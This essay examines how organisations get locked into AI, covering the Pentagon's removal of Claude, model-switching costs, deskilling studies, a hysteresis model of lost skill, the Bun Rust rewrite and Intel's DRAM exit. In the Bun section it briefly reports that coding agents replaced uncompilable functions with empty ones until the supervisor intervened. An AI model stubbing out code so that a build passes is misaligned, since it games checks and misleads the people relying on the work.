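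How long an organisation takes to learn that it was wrong depends mostly on the kind of work. An algorithm might predict more defaults from loan files than a person would, but if a borrower stops paying in the third year, the lender sees the default only then, whichever of them approved the loan. When results take this long, an agent that makes decisions faster than people do can also make more bad ones before the first results arrive.

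## How hard is it to stop using AI once work is built around it?

An organisation that builds its daily work around AI may find it hard to stop for two reasons. It may depend on one particular AI system, because staff have written instructions for it, tested their software with it, connected it to their data and obtained security approval for it. Or it may depend on AI of any kind, because the people who used to do the work have left or lost the skill.

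Suppose the permit office uses an AI system to assess house extensions. If the supplier closes, the office needs another supplier and some weeks of testing. But if a court rules that people must assess the applications, the office needs clerks who can read a building plan. An office that tries a new AI system every month could easily replace a failed supplier, but it may have gone years without employing anyone who can read a plan.

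### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to remove Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that many of its staff relied on. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Staff used it to search large sets of data and to write software. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, also relied on Claude, and many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

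Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted no such limits. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, labeled the company a supply-chain risk and gave his department six months to stop using its products (dates from a BBC report republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop within six months too, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the department had to replace Anthropic's model, Claude, while using it in a war. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that defense leaders had realized how indispensable Anthropic was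 and what they risked if they lost access.

The six-month limit looked too short. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran.

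Many users did not want to give up Claude. Reuters found staff who were slow to replace it because they were still building workflows with it, and developers who would lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some people went back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. This resembles the adaptive expectation effects in Sydow and colleagues' theory. People who expect the ban to end have little reason to rebuild their workflows for another model. If enough of them wait, the replacements improve slowly, Claude still looks indispensable, and a settlement becomes more attractive.

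In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The deadline passed in late August without a settlement. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people familiar with the matter said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. If the official was right, removal took a little over seven months, about five weeks more than Hegseth had allowed.

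A few days later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which an organisation can download and run itself. Sankar had reason to make the change sound easy. Palantir runs Maven, and he said in the same interview that customers' ability to switch models was driving its commercial growth. In March its chief executive had told CNBC that Palantir's products were "integrated with Anthropic" (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026).

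Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, drew the opposite lesson, telling the BBC that the time the change took showed that such systems are "not just plug and play". She and Sankar may both be right. If staff kept using Claude until its replacements worked, the change could be slow and still do little harm to operations. Organisations often run an old system past its deadline to avoid a period of poorer performance, but Hegseth had told staff not to do this.

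### Why it took seven months and not eighteen

Saunders's estimate was for certifying one replacement system, and the department could work on several at once. By October it had contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The government also sets its own certification rules, so a determined department can presumably speed up the process, though nobody can speed up the recovery of a lost skill in the same way. The dependence was also recent. The government had used Anthropic's products only since 2024, while the IRS has been connecting systems to its master file since the 1960s.

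It is less clear whether the department has stopped using Claude completely. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the department did not use Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is narrower than the statement of 5 October and could leave room for other uses. The accounts also come from officials, contractors and a vendor, who all have an interest in how the story is told. They are better evidence of roughly when Claude was removed than of how difficult or expensive the removal was.

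The courts have kept a return to Anthropic possible. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A California court struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in September. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argued that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case. In March, officials and contractors were already considering whether to move fully to another supplier or to leave in a way that allowed a quick return. Keeping old workflows usable costs money and pays off only if the ban ends.

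Contractors face the same problem even though they didn't make the decision. As long as the remaining designation stands, a company that uses Claude in work for the government risks breaching its contract. A supplier can also end the relationship, as OpenAI planned to do in November 2026 with Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers. The customer then has to meet the supplier's deadline, unless its contract gives it more time.

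### What companies report about changing models

The Pentagon had to change everything at once, under orders. Companies usually change models because a better or cheaper one has appeared. Many use software called a gateway, which lets an engineer select a different model by editing one line of code. In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports the answers:

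| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The company had replaced a model | 47% of all respondents |
| The change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% of those who had replaced one |
| It took more than a month | 36% of those who had replaced one |
| It took almost no effort | 13% of those who had replaced one |
| The new model did as well as the old one or better | 55% of those who had replaced one |

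The 36% are part of the 70%. The other 45% in the last row either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the old model.

Engineers fit their software to the model they start with. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that a new model may behave differently inside that software, and that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. He considers the harness most important. This is the code that gives the model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. PayPal had the same difficulty with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples. It had to repeat the training for each new model, so it decided to do less fine-tuning.

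These are the complementarity effects described earlier. Every prompt, test and tool that suits the current model makes that model a little more useful and a different one a little harder to adopt. A few weeks is still short compared with the switching costs in the other cases here, but the weeks add up because a new leading model arrives every few months. A company that spent four weeks on each change and changed three times a year would spend nearly a quarter of the year switching. It could instead skip some new models. Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, said he would probably stick with the existing model in a production system.

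The 53% of firms that had not replaced a model include those that considered it but gave up because it was too expensive, as well as those that never wanted to. The survey does not separate the two groups, so it probably makes changing models look easier than it is. On the other hand, a firm whose change went badly may be more likely to remember how long it took. VentureBeat did not ask why companies had changed models, which parts they had to rework or whether they used a gateway, so the survey cannot show whether gateways help.

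### Could people take the work back?

The Pentagon replaced one AI model with several others, and nearly every company in the survey that gave up a model presumably did the same, so these cases don't show whether an organisation could do the work without AI. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is 4,000 hours of work against four. Sankar is a vendor, but even if the true saving were a tenth as large, the department would need a large planning staff before it could return to the old method. The people who went back to Excel in March could do so because they still remembered how to do the work that way.

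Whether people remember how to do a task depends partly on what they do while AI does it. The clearest warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after they began using AI to spot adenomas at the end of 2021. Once the centres had AI, the date of the examination decided at random whether a doctor used it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

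Before AI was introduced, the experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). A fall of six points in three months is large. The doctors may have come to expect the software to point things out, and so looked less carefully when it was off.

Other numbers from the same study make this less certain. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations after the change, which is better than they did without AI in the same months but worse than they did before anyone had AI. Something else may therefore have lowered both rates. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later three months, nearly three-quarters more than before, and busier doctors may find less. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would have helped to separate the two explanations,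 but the study had none.

AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, to complete tasks with a software library they did not know. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. On a quiz about the library right afterwards, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without AI. Programmers who let the assistant write the code did worst, while those who asked it for explanations did about as well as the group without it.

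This study is a better experiment than the one on colonoscopy because participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not. But it measured only about an hour of learning, and a programmer who uses the library every day for a year may catch up. The result matters here because organisations replace their staff. If new clerks in the permit office never acquire the skills of the experienced ones, the office will lose those skills as the experienced clerks retire, even if none of them forgets anything.

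Older automation gives some idea of what happens to skills over the longer run. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the plane was and noticing that an instrument had failed. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which people kept continuous-control skills but forgot sequences of steps.

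AI does not always weaken people's skills. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) gives the productivity gain as 14% on average and 34% for novices. When the system broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it arrived. They had apparently learned from the replies, which drew on what the best agents did. The Polish doctors had the opposite result when they worked without their AI. One plausible reason is that the support agents read and used good answers all day, while the software in the Polish centres only marked places on a screen.

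### A model in which skill does not return

If skill only fades, an organisation can withdraw AI and practise until the skill is back. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, asks when this would fail. The model describes an organisation's adaptive capacity, meaning its ability to handle unfamiliar problems, as a stock z between 0 and 1. It resembles Benkard's stock of experience at Lockheed. People add to it when they explore, that is, when they diagnose problems themselves, test alternatives and correct mistakes. It shrinks when all their work is routine. Two equations describe this:

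s = s₀ − αa

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here a is how intensively the organisation uses AI, from 0 to 1, s is the amount of exploration, and s₀ is the amount without AI. The parameter α measures how much exploration AI displaces. In the second equation, the first term is the capacity that people build, at rate η, and the second is the capacity they lose, at rate ρ. The exponent γ is greater than 1 because beginners learn faster when they have mentors and working routines to learn from, so rebuilding is very slow when little capacity is left.

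Battu illustrates the model with s₀ = 0.85, α = 0.6, η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2. Capacity then settles at 0.95 without AI and at 0.71 with AI at half intensity. Above an intensity of about 0.58, the only stable level is zero, and capacity keeps falling towards it. A small increase in AI use near that point therefore has a large effect, though it may take years to appear.

If the organisation withdraws AI while capacity is above 0.046, capacity climbs back to 0.95. Below that level, it keeps falling even though nobody is using AI any more. This is hysteresis, the failure of a system to return to its earlier state when the cause of the change is removed.

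The model has no calendar, but Lockheed's figures can supply a rough one. If capacity that nobody uses fades by 4% a month, as Benkard estimated for aircraft workers, one unit of time in the model is about two years. Solving the equations for an organisation that uses AI at full intensity and then stops gives these results:

| Years of full AI use | Capacity left | Years to return to 0.9 after stopping |
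|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | about 2 |
| 4 | 0.33 | about 4 |
| 8 | 0.10 | about 12 |
| 11 | 0.04 | never |

After a little over ten years of using AI, a firm can no longer recover by stopping. It can recover if it stops sooner, but recovery takes disproportionately longer the longer it has used AI. Going from four to eight years of use triples the recovery time.

Capacity also affects whether an organisation can leave an outdated way of working. In Battu's model, the rate of leaving is roughly proportional to e^(−b/z), where z is capacity and b is the height of the barrier, such as the cost of new equipment and the difficulty of getting everyone to change together. If capacity falls from 0.95 to 0.5, the rate of leaving falls by a factor of about 2.6 when the barrier is 1, and about 17 when it is 3. The same loss of skill hardly matters to an organisation that can change easily, but it can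 prevent one with high barriers from leaving. Routine work may not reveal the problem, because capacity matters only when something unfamiliar happens.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to a real organisation. One of the two assumptions that produce the trap is that γ is greater than 1. If it is less than 1, a small remainder of skill regrows quickly and the organisation recovers smoothly. Nobody seems to have measured γ, but a value above 1 is plausible for surgery, where a trainee needs a surgeon to learn from, and less plausible for work that people can learn from a manual.

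The other assumption is that AI displaces exploration, so that α is positive. Battu notes that the result reverses if AI leads people to explore more, for example by offering competing explanations for them to judge. There is some evidence that a system's design can change its effect. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practice sessions in mathematics. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, which they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice results by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam results, but did not improve them. In Espinal Maya's model, which also has two stable states, an "automation trap" and an "augmentation regime", the outcome depends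 on how a firm arranges work around the AI, particularly on who has authority to decide.

The model also has no labour market. Battu says that recovery from the low state needs a direct investment in capability or some other change to how people learn, and suggests apprenticeships, protected practice and retraining. In practice, the simplest investment is to hire someone who still has the skill, but this works only while other organisations train such people. Battu argues that users adopt more AI than is good for society because others share in the value of people who can handle unfamiliar problems. A firm that lets its skills fade and plans to hire later depends on its competitors not doing the same.

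### When the cheaper option stays cheaper

In Battu's model, an organisation cannot return to human work because the skill has gone. Banerjee and Singh (2026) give a different reason in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. They model an organisation that gives each task to whichever costs less, a person or an AI system, including the expected cost of errors, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. From this they derive a condition for AI to replace people, and a corollary that automation is irreversible.

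The result depends on Banerjee and Singh's assumption that the cost of AI capability grows no faster than the cost of human skill. They assume this because more skilled people need more training and higher pay, while an AI system costs a great deal to train but little for each additional use. They also divide the training cost among all the organisations that use the system. If training costs $1 million, each of ten organisations bears $100,000, and each of a thousand bears $1,000. AI then becomes cheaper as more organisations adopt it, even if it does not improve, and returning to people looks worse each year.

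Banerjee and Singh call their cost assumption a modelling premise, not a universal empirical claim, and say that other assumptions would give other results. Their model also leaves out political and legal responses, which ended the Pentagon's use of Claude. Even a firm that decides by comparing costs can find that it estimated them wrongly. Suppose a person costs $50,000 a year and an AI system costs $20,000, plus an expected $15,000 for mistakes, so the firm chooses AI. If the mistakes turn out to cost $40,000, the AI system costs $60,000 and the firm should go back to a person. It can do so only if it can still find one, and Battu's argument would matter here.

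### Companies that hired people again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that went back to hiring people after moving work to AI. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. The company said this was two-thirds of its customer service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always speak to a person.

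Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts sooner. In the summer of 2025 it decided to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The bank's union said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised to the staff.

These cases count against a strong claim that automation is irreversible. Both firms found they had misjudged the quality or amount of work the AI could do, and both were able to correct the mistake within about fifteen months. But Klarna still used its AI assistant for most chats and only added people for the rest. The bank's reversal was easier still, because it withdrew the job cuts so soon that it hardly had to replace anyone.

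Customer service is also easy work to take back. Many people have done it, new agents can learn it in weeks, and a firm can recruit from the many other companies that still employ agents. A hospital that wanted its own doctors to read scans again, or an army that wanted fifty planners, would find fewer candidates and wait longer for them to become good. The firm-specific knowledge that Leonard described is harder to recover in any trade, because nobody outside the firm ever had it.

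Klarna and the bank also changed their minds early. In the table worked out from Battu's model, an organisation that stops after two years recovers most of its skill in about two more, so the model would predict quick reversals like theirs. A harder test would be an organisation that tried to bring people back after ten years, but no firm has used systems like Klarna's for that long.

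## Does AI make it cheaper to change course?

Much of the cost of changing course comes from rewriting systems and retraining people, and AI can reduce both. It can read old code, write new code, and help people do unfamiliar work sooner. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (Wolfe, Choe and Kidd, 2025) cites an experiment in which people using ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks 40% faster and with better results, and the weakest performers improved most. If new work benefits in the same way, an organisation's performance recovers sooner after it changes methods.

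AI could also weaken the competency trap. If a serious trial of an unfamiliar method takes a week, managers can find out how good it is before they commit. An option that was impractical because it needed three years could then become practical, even if the firm had no more money or patience than before.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began it in 2021 in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Bun's developers sometimes forgot to, or released it twice, which made Bun leak memory or crash. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before a program runs.

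In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines by hand, with no time for fixing bugs or adding features. "We never would've done that," he writes. He says the choice of language was a "one-way decision" until very recently, which made Rust what this report calls a foreclosed option.

In May 2026 he did it with AI agents in 11 days:

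1. He spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out which part of the program should release each piece of memory.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial, and then the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for errors and a fourth made corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once.
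3. The new code did not compile, so agents worked through about 16,000 error messages.
4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six platforms.

Sumner watched the agents and changed their instructions when they went wrong. At one stage, when a function would not compile, they were replacing it with an empty one. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line.

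The speed also removed an old problem with rewrites. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes a typical project that should take nine months. By then, colleagues have added so much to the old program that six months of work remain, and they add more during those six months. If each month of rewriting creates two-thirds of a month of further work, the project takes 9 ÷ (1 − 2/3), or 27 months. If AI rewrites code thirty times faster while colleagues add features at the old rate, their additions increase the work by only about 2%.

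### How far to trust the result

Merging the new code into Bun's main version took eleven days. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 August as the date of the stable release, 109 days after the work began. Some of that time went into the many features that were also added to the release. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and that the rewrite introduced 19 known ones, since corrected. In one test of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB.

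Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the AI model that did the work, so he has reason to present the results favorably. Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which shows that Anthropic relies on the new version in one of its own products. Prisma, a database company, had found that Bun's database connections could silently stop working after a paused program resumed. One of its engineers told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same failures perfectly, and Prisma put it into production.

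The sharpest critic is Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, who is not neutral either. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough to check a million lines that no person had reviewed. He also says Bun's team told him they were not fuzzing the old code (feeding it random input to find crashes). Sumner says they were fuzzing it around the clock.

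Kelley is right that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, as the 19 new bugs show. But a translation faces an easier standard than a new program, because it has to behave like the old one, even where the old one was wrong. Bun had over a million automated checks of that behaviour. It also had tests in TypeScript, which did not depend on whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust.

Sumner kept the translation as literal as possible so that his team could still understand the code. A commenter in a forum discussion of Kelley's post, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the $165,000 therefore did not buy a proper rewrite, which would cost more. Sumner also expects further work, because Rust's usual guarantees do not fully apply to about 4% of the new code. Even so, his team now has a better starting point than the old code, which it previously could not afford to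 replace.

### Large companies and old mainframes

Gergely thinks others can do the same if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Many organisations with old systems lack the first two.

Results inside large companies have been good but less dramatic. At Google, Ziftci and colleagues (2025) studied 39 code migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. An AI model wrote 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers themselves estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. They used much older models than Sumner did.

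For mainframe-era code, AI's main benefit may be in helping developers understand it. Morgan Stanley told the Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that its in-house AI tool had gone through 9 million lines of old code since January, including code in COBOL, and had saved developers 280,000 hours, or nearly two minutes a line. The tool describes in plain English what the old code does, and developers write a replacement from the description. The 280,000 hours is the bank's own figure for time saved on reading code, and it doesn't show how many old systems have been switched off.

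Such a tool would help the IRS, which has trouble finding people who understand its master file. But writing code is only part of replacing the system. Suppose a ten-year project needs four years for writing code and six for testing it, moving records, training staff and waiting for gaps between tax seasons. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years, and even if the code appears instantly, it takes six. With the 10% yearly chance of interruption assumed earlier, shortening the project from ten years to 6.4 raises the chance of finishing without an interruption from 35% to 51%. AI could raise it further by speeding up the testing too, though the project would still have to wait for gaps between tax seasons.

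### Can a firm become good at changing?

A firm that rewrote its systems often might get better at it. Teece, Pisano and Shuen's 1997 paper popularized the general idea as "dynamic capabilities", meaning a firm's ability to build and rearrange its skills and assets as conditions change. Examples include developing new products and buying other companies. On this view, rigidity is not inevitable, because a firm can learn to change.

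*Overcoming path-dependent dynamic capabilities* (Keller, Konlechner and colleagues, 2022) replies that an ability a firm has learned through practice can become path dependent through the same self-reinforcing mechanisms as any other. Schlecker, a German drugstore chain, was very good at opening branches and went bankrupt after opening too many. The reply builds on the original paper, which had described firms making "quasi-irreversible commitments to certain domains of competence".

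Keller and colleagues think dynamic capabilities work best when change is continuous and roughly predictable. Oil companies, for example, keep finding new reserves by methods they have refined for decades. When conditions change abruptly, the practised response may be wrong, and a firm that is good at it will carry it out quickly and on a large scale.

Skill at AI-assisted software rewriting could also become a core rigidity. The method works best where automatic tests can check the result. A firm that becomes good at it may prefer projects that faithfully copy an existing system, because it can check them, and put off changes whose success nobody can test in advance. It could then replace all its software every two years and still sell the same thing to the same customers.

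A capability for changing the other capabilities would not solve this, since it could become rigid too. Keller and colleagues therefore rely on managers making one-off decisions that break with routine. Their main example is Pfizer, which until 2009 had grown largely by buying other drug companies while its own research dwindled. Its managers then rebuilt the research and cut its treatment areas from 14 to five. The article is theoretical, and one success chosen to illustrate it provides little evidence of how often such decisions work.

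They also assume that the push for change must come from outside the part of the firm that is stuck. Bun fits this badly, because Sumner started the change himself, though he had written the first version in Zig and knew it as well as anyone. But he was free to spend a week on an experiment he expected to fail, which few people in a tax agency are. AI made his decision much easier to carry out. It would have helped Polaroid less, because Polaroid already had its digital camera.

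### Perfecting the old process

Cheaper change can also mean cheaper improvement of what an organisation already does. Wolfe and colleagues sort uses of AI by whether they alter the organisation a little or a lot, and whether they shrink or expand what people contribute. This gives four patterns:

- Individual augmentation gives employees tools for single tasks, such as drafting an email.
- Process automation puts AI into an existing workflow, while people handle exceptions.
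- Workforce substitution hands whole jobs to AI.
- Collaborative intelligence redesigns the work around people and AI together, and Wolfe and colleagues find it much less common than the other three.

They argue that most organisations use AI to speed up work designed for an earlier period, a condition they call paradigmatic lock-in. Process automation writes the current approval steps and reporting lines into software, which makes departing from them more expensive. They cite as a precedent the enterprise software of the 1990s and 2000s, which ran a company's purchasing and accounts in one system. Companies often had to adapt to how the software worked and then found it very hard to change.

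Organisations can drift into a strategy they never decided on, known as an emergent strategy, through a series of steps that each save money. For example, a chatbot first drafts replies for a support agent, then answers simple questions alone, and finally replaces part of the department.

The evidence for lock-in is thin. Wolfe and colleagues cite a 2025 MIT finding that 95% of organisations saw no measurable profit from generative AI, but the projects could equally have been new or badly run. Two of the three authors also have ties to Avanade, a consultancy, and consultancies benefit if clients believe they need a deeper transformation. The comparison with enterprise software may also be out of date, since AI could make that software much cheaper to alter.

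If AI cut the time the permit office takes to approve a house extension from two days to ten minutes, the manager would have even more reason to concentrate on extensions. The office could use the same AI to rebuild its work on chemical plants, but only the extensions would show a quick return.

### When AI does both the old work and the new

In the earlier learning-curve example, method A costs 10 at first and B costs 12, but B improves faster. Now compare an office that handles 1,000 cases a year with an AI-run operation that handles 1,000 a day. Both use A for a year and then switch to B. Assume that the same learning curves apply to both:

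| | 1,000 cases a year | 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of A before the switch | 1,000 | 365,000 |
| Cost of A by then | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Uses before B matches it | 107 | about 4,300 |
| Time that takes | 39 days | a little over 4 days |
| Extra cost up to then | 105 | about 720 |

The AI-run operation gets through the bad period in about a tenth of the time, so a deadline is much less likely to rule out the switch. But switching costs it nearly seven times as much, because it has become so good at A. An organisation short of time would therefore prefer the AI-run operation, but one short of money might not.

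The assumption about learning is optimistic. A clerk improves by doing the work, but an AI system may repeat the same mistake 1,000 times a day until somebody corrects its instructions or retrains it. The fast operation also needs enough cases to learn from. Even with AI, the permit office receives only ten industrial applications a year, although the system could practise on old ones if the office kept good records.

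Rivals have the same tools, and when they can rebuild their products in weeks, a firm may have less time to change course. Cutting a change from three years to one doesn't help if the firm now has only six months to make it.

### What a rewrite leaves where it was

AI makes commitments cheapest to undo when they consist of code and somebody can check that the code behaves correctly. Documents, templates and software connections are similar. Retraining becomes cheaper where AI can coach people through the work, though an earlier experiment suggests that people learn less when they let AI do the work.

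Bun could change so quickly partly because little outside it had to change. Its users type the same commands, and their programs run as before. Because Bun is a tool that people install, it had no customer accounts to move. A bank or tax agency has decades of records whose meaning may depend on the old system's rules, and a mistake in one record can cost a person money. AI can convert the records and flag the doubtful ones, but someone has to decide what those were supposed to mean.

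Certificates and contracts depend on other people's timetables. An auditor who approved the old system has to examine the new one, and a five-year contract runs its full term however quickly the supplier can rewrite its software. AI may help prepare the paperwork, but it does not shorten a notice period.

Customers also care how a firm changes. In *I've Given Up on Bun*, a developer writing as Hulk in Public described leaving Bun because of how its team had carried out the rewrite, while calling both languages excellent. One blog post is weak evidence of how other users reacted, given Bun's 22 million monthly downloads. But a sudden change can reduce the trust that Dierickx and Cool described, even when the product gets better.

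Rewriting software with AI also commits a firm to its AI supplier. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that as AI takes over the making of software, control over the means of making it becomes a new source of path dependence, including for whole countries. Sumner had used an early version of Anthropic's Fable model to port Bun, and according to Gergely, American export controls later made Fable unavailable for a time. The port was already finished, but a firm halfway through one would have had to wait or continue with another model.

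## Can options disappear before strategists notice?

AI may make it cheaper to change course, but managers first have to realise that they need to. The invented permit office's monthly report lists the applications received and how long each took. An investor who hears that the office has no engineers builds his factory in another city and never applies. He does not appear in the report, and its figures improve every year because nearly all the remaining applications are for house extensions. Organisations missed losses like this long before AI, partly because they collect evidence mainly about what they already do.

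### The hot-stove effect

An organisation that tries something, gets a poor result and drops it won't find out whether the result was bad luck. A misleadingly good result does less lasting damage, because the organisation carries on and later results correct the first impression. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argue that the effect turns organisations against risky and novel options, even if nobody in them dislikes risk or change.

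In the competency trap, the familiar method does perform better today, but with the hot-stove effect the organisation may have misjudged an abandoned option that is already just as good.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if the organisation tries the option less often instead of avoiding it completely. For example, a firm that prefers graduates of one university may hire a few from another when it runs short, but it will still tend to underrate them.

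Suppose the permit office tests a new way of assessing applications that is exactly as good as the present one. Call its true average score 0, with single results scattered around that by about 1. Staff try it twice. If the two results average above 0, they try it ten more times, and if not, only once more. They then average all the results:

| Average of the first two trials | Further trials | Expected average of all trials |
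|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 2 ÷ 12 = +0.17 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 ÷ 3 = −0.67 |

Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the ten further trials after a good start almost cancel its effect on the average, while a bad start keeps most of its weight. Over all possible starts, the office's final average is −0.14, and about 59% of offices that followed this procedure would rate the method below its true value. If offices dropped the method after a bad start, the average would be −0.24. If they always ran the same number of further trials, it would be 0.

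The staff in this example include every result and weight them all equally. Denrell also considers more sophisticated learners, who allow for how little a small sample proves. Their estimates are right on average, but most of these learners still end up with a lower opinion of the option than they started with, because a few large upward revisions balance many small downward ones.

The bias fades as trials accumulate, so it matters most for things an organisation does rarely, such as entering a new market. Experiments with individuals support the effect, as does some field evidence. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin which found that executives who had worked for firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less than other executives. That fits the theory, although some of them may have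 drawn accurate lessons about debt.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel's top managers took years to act on losses they could see in their own accounts. The company had invented the DRAM, a kind of memory chip, and had long regarded itself as "the DRAM company", according to Burgelman (1991) in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, puts Intel's share of the DRAM market at more than 80% in the 1970s and only 2–3% by 1984. Yet at the end of 1984, according to Burgelman (2005) in *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*, top management still faced the question of whether to leave the market. The trade news site WhatTheyThink dates Gordon Moore and Andy Grove's decision to leave to mid-1985, after several years of losses.

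Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, reports that two executives at nearby National Semiconductor saw Japanese chipmakers as a major threat as early as 1977. Into the early 1980s, Intel's leaders still attributed Japanese success mostly to government subsidies, easy capital and a closed home market. In 1980 Intel could not meet demand for DRAMs and had to send customers to Japanese suppliers. The same year, the magazine *Dun's Review* voted Intel one of the five best-managed companies in America. Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996) traces the earliest hints that Intel should leave the DRAM market to managers returning from Japan, who said they felt derided there.

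In Burgelman's account, which Lécuyer summarises, middle managers effectively took Intel out of the DRAM market in 1983 and 1984 by giving factory capacity to microprocessors, and Moore and Grove later endorsed the exit. If that is right, Intel had an emergent strategy for a year or two before its leaders adopted it.

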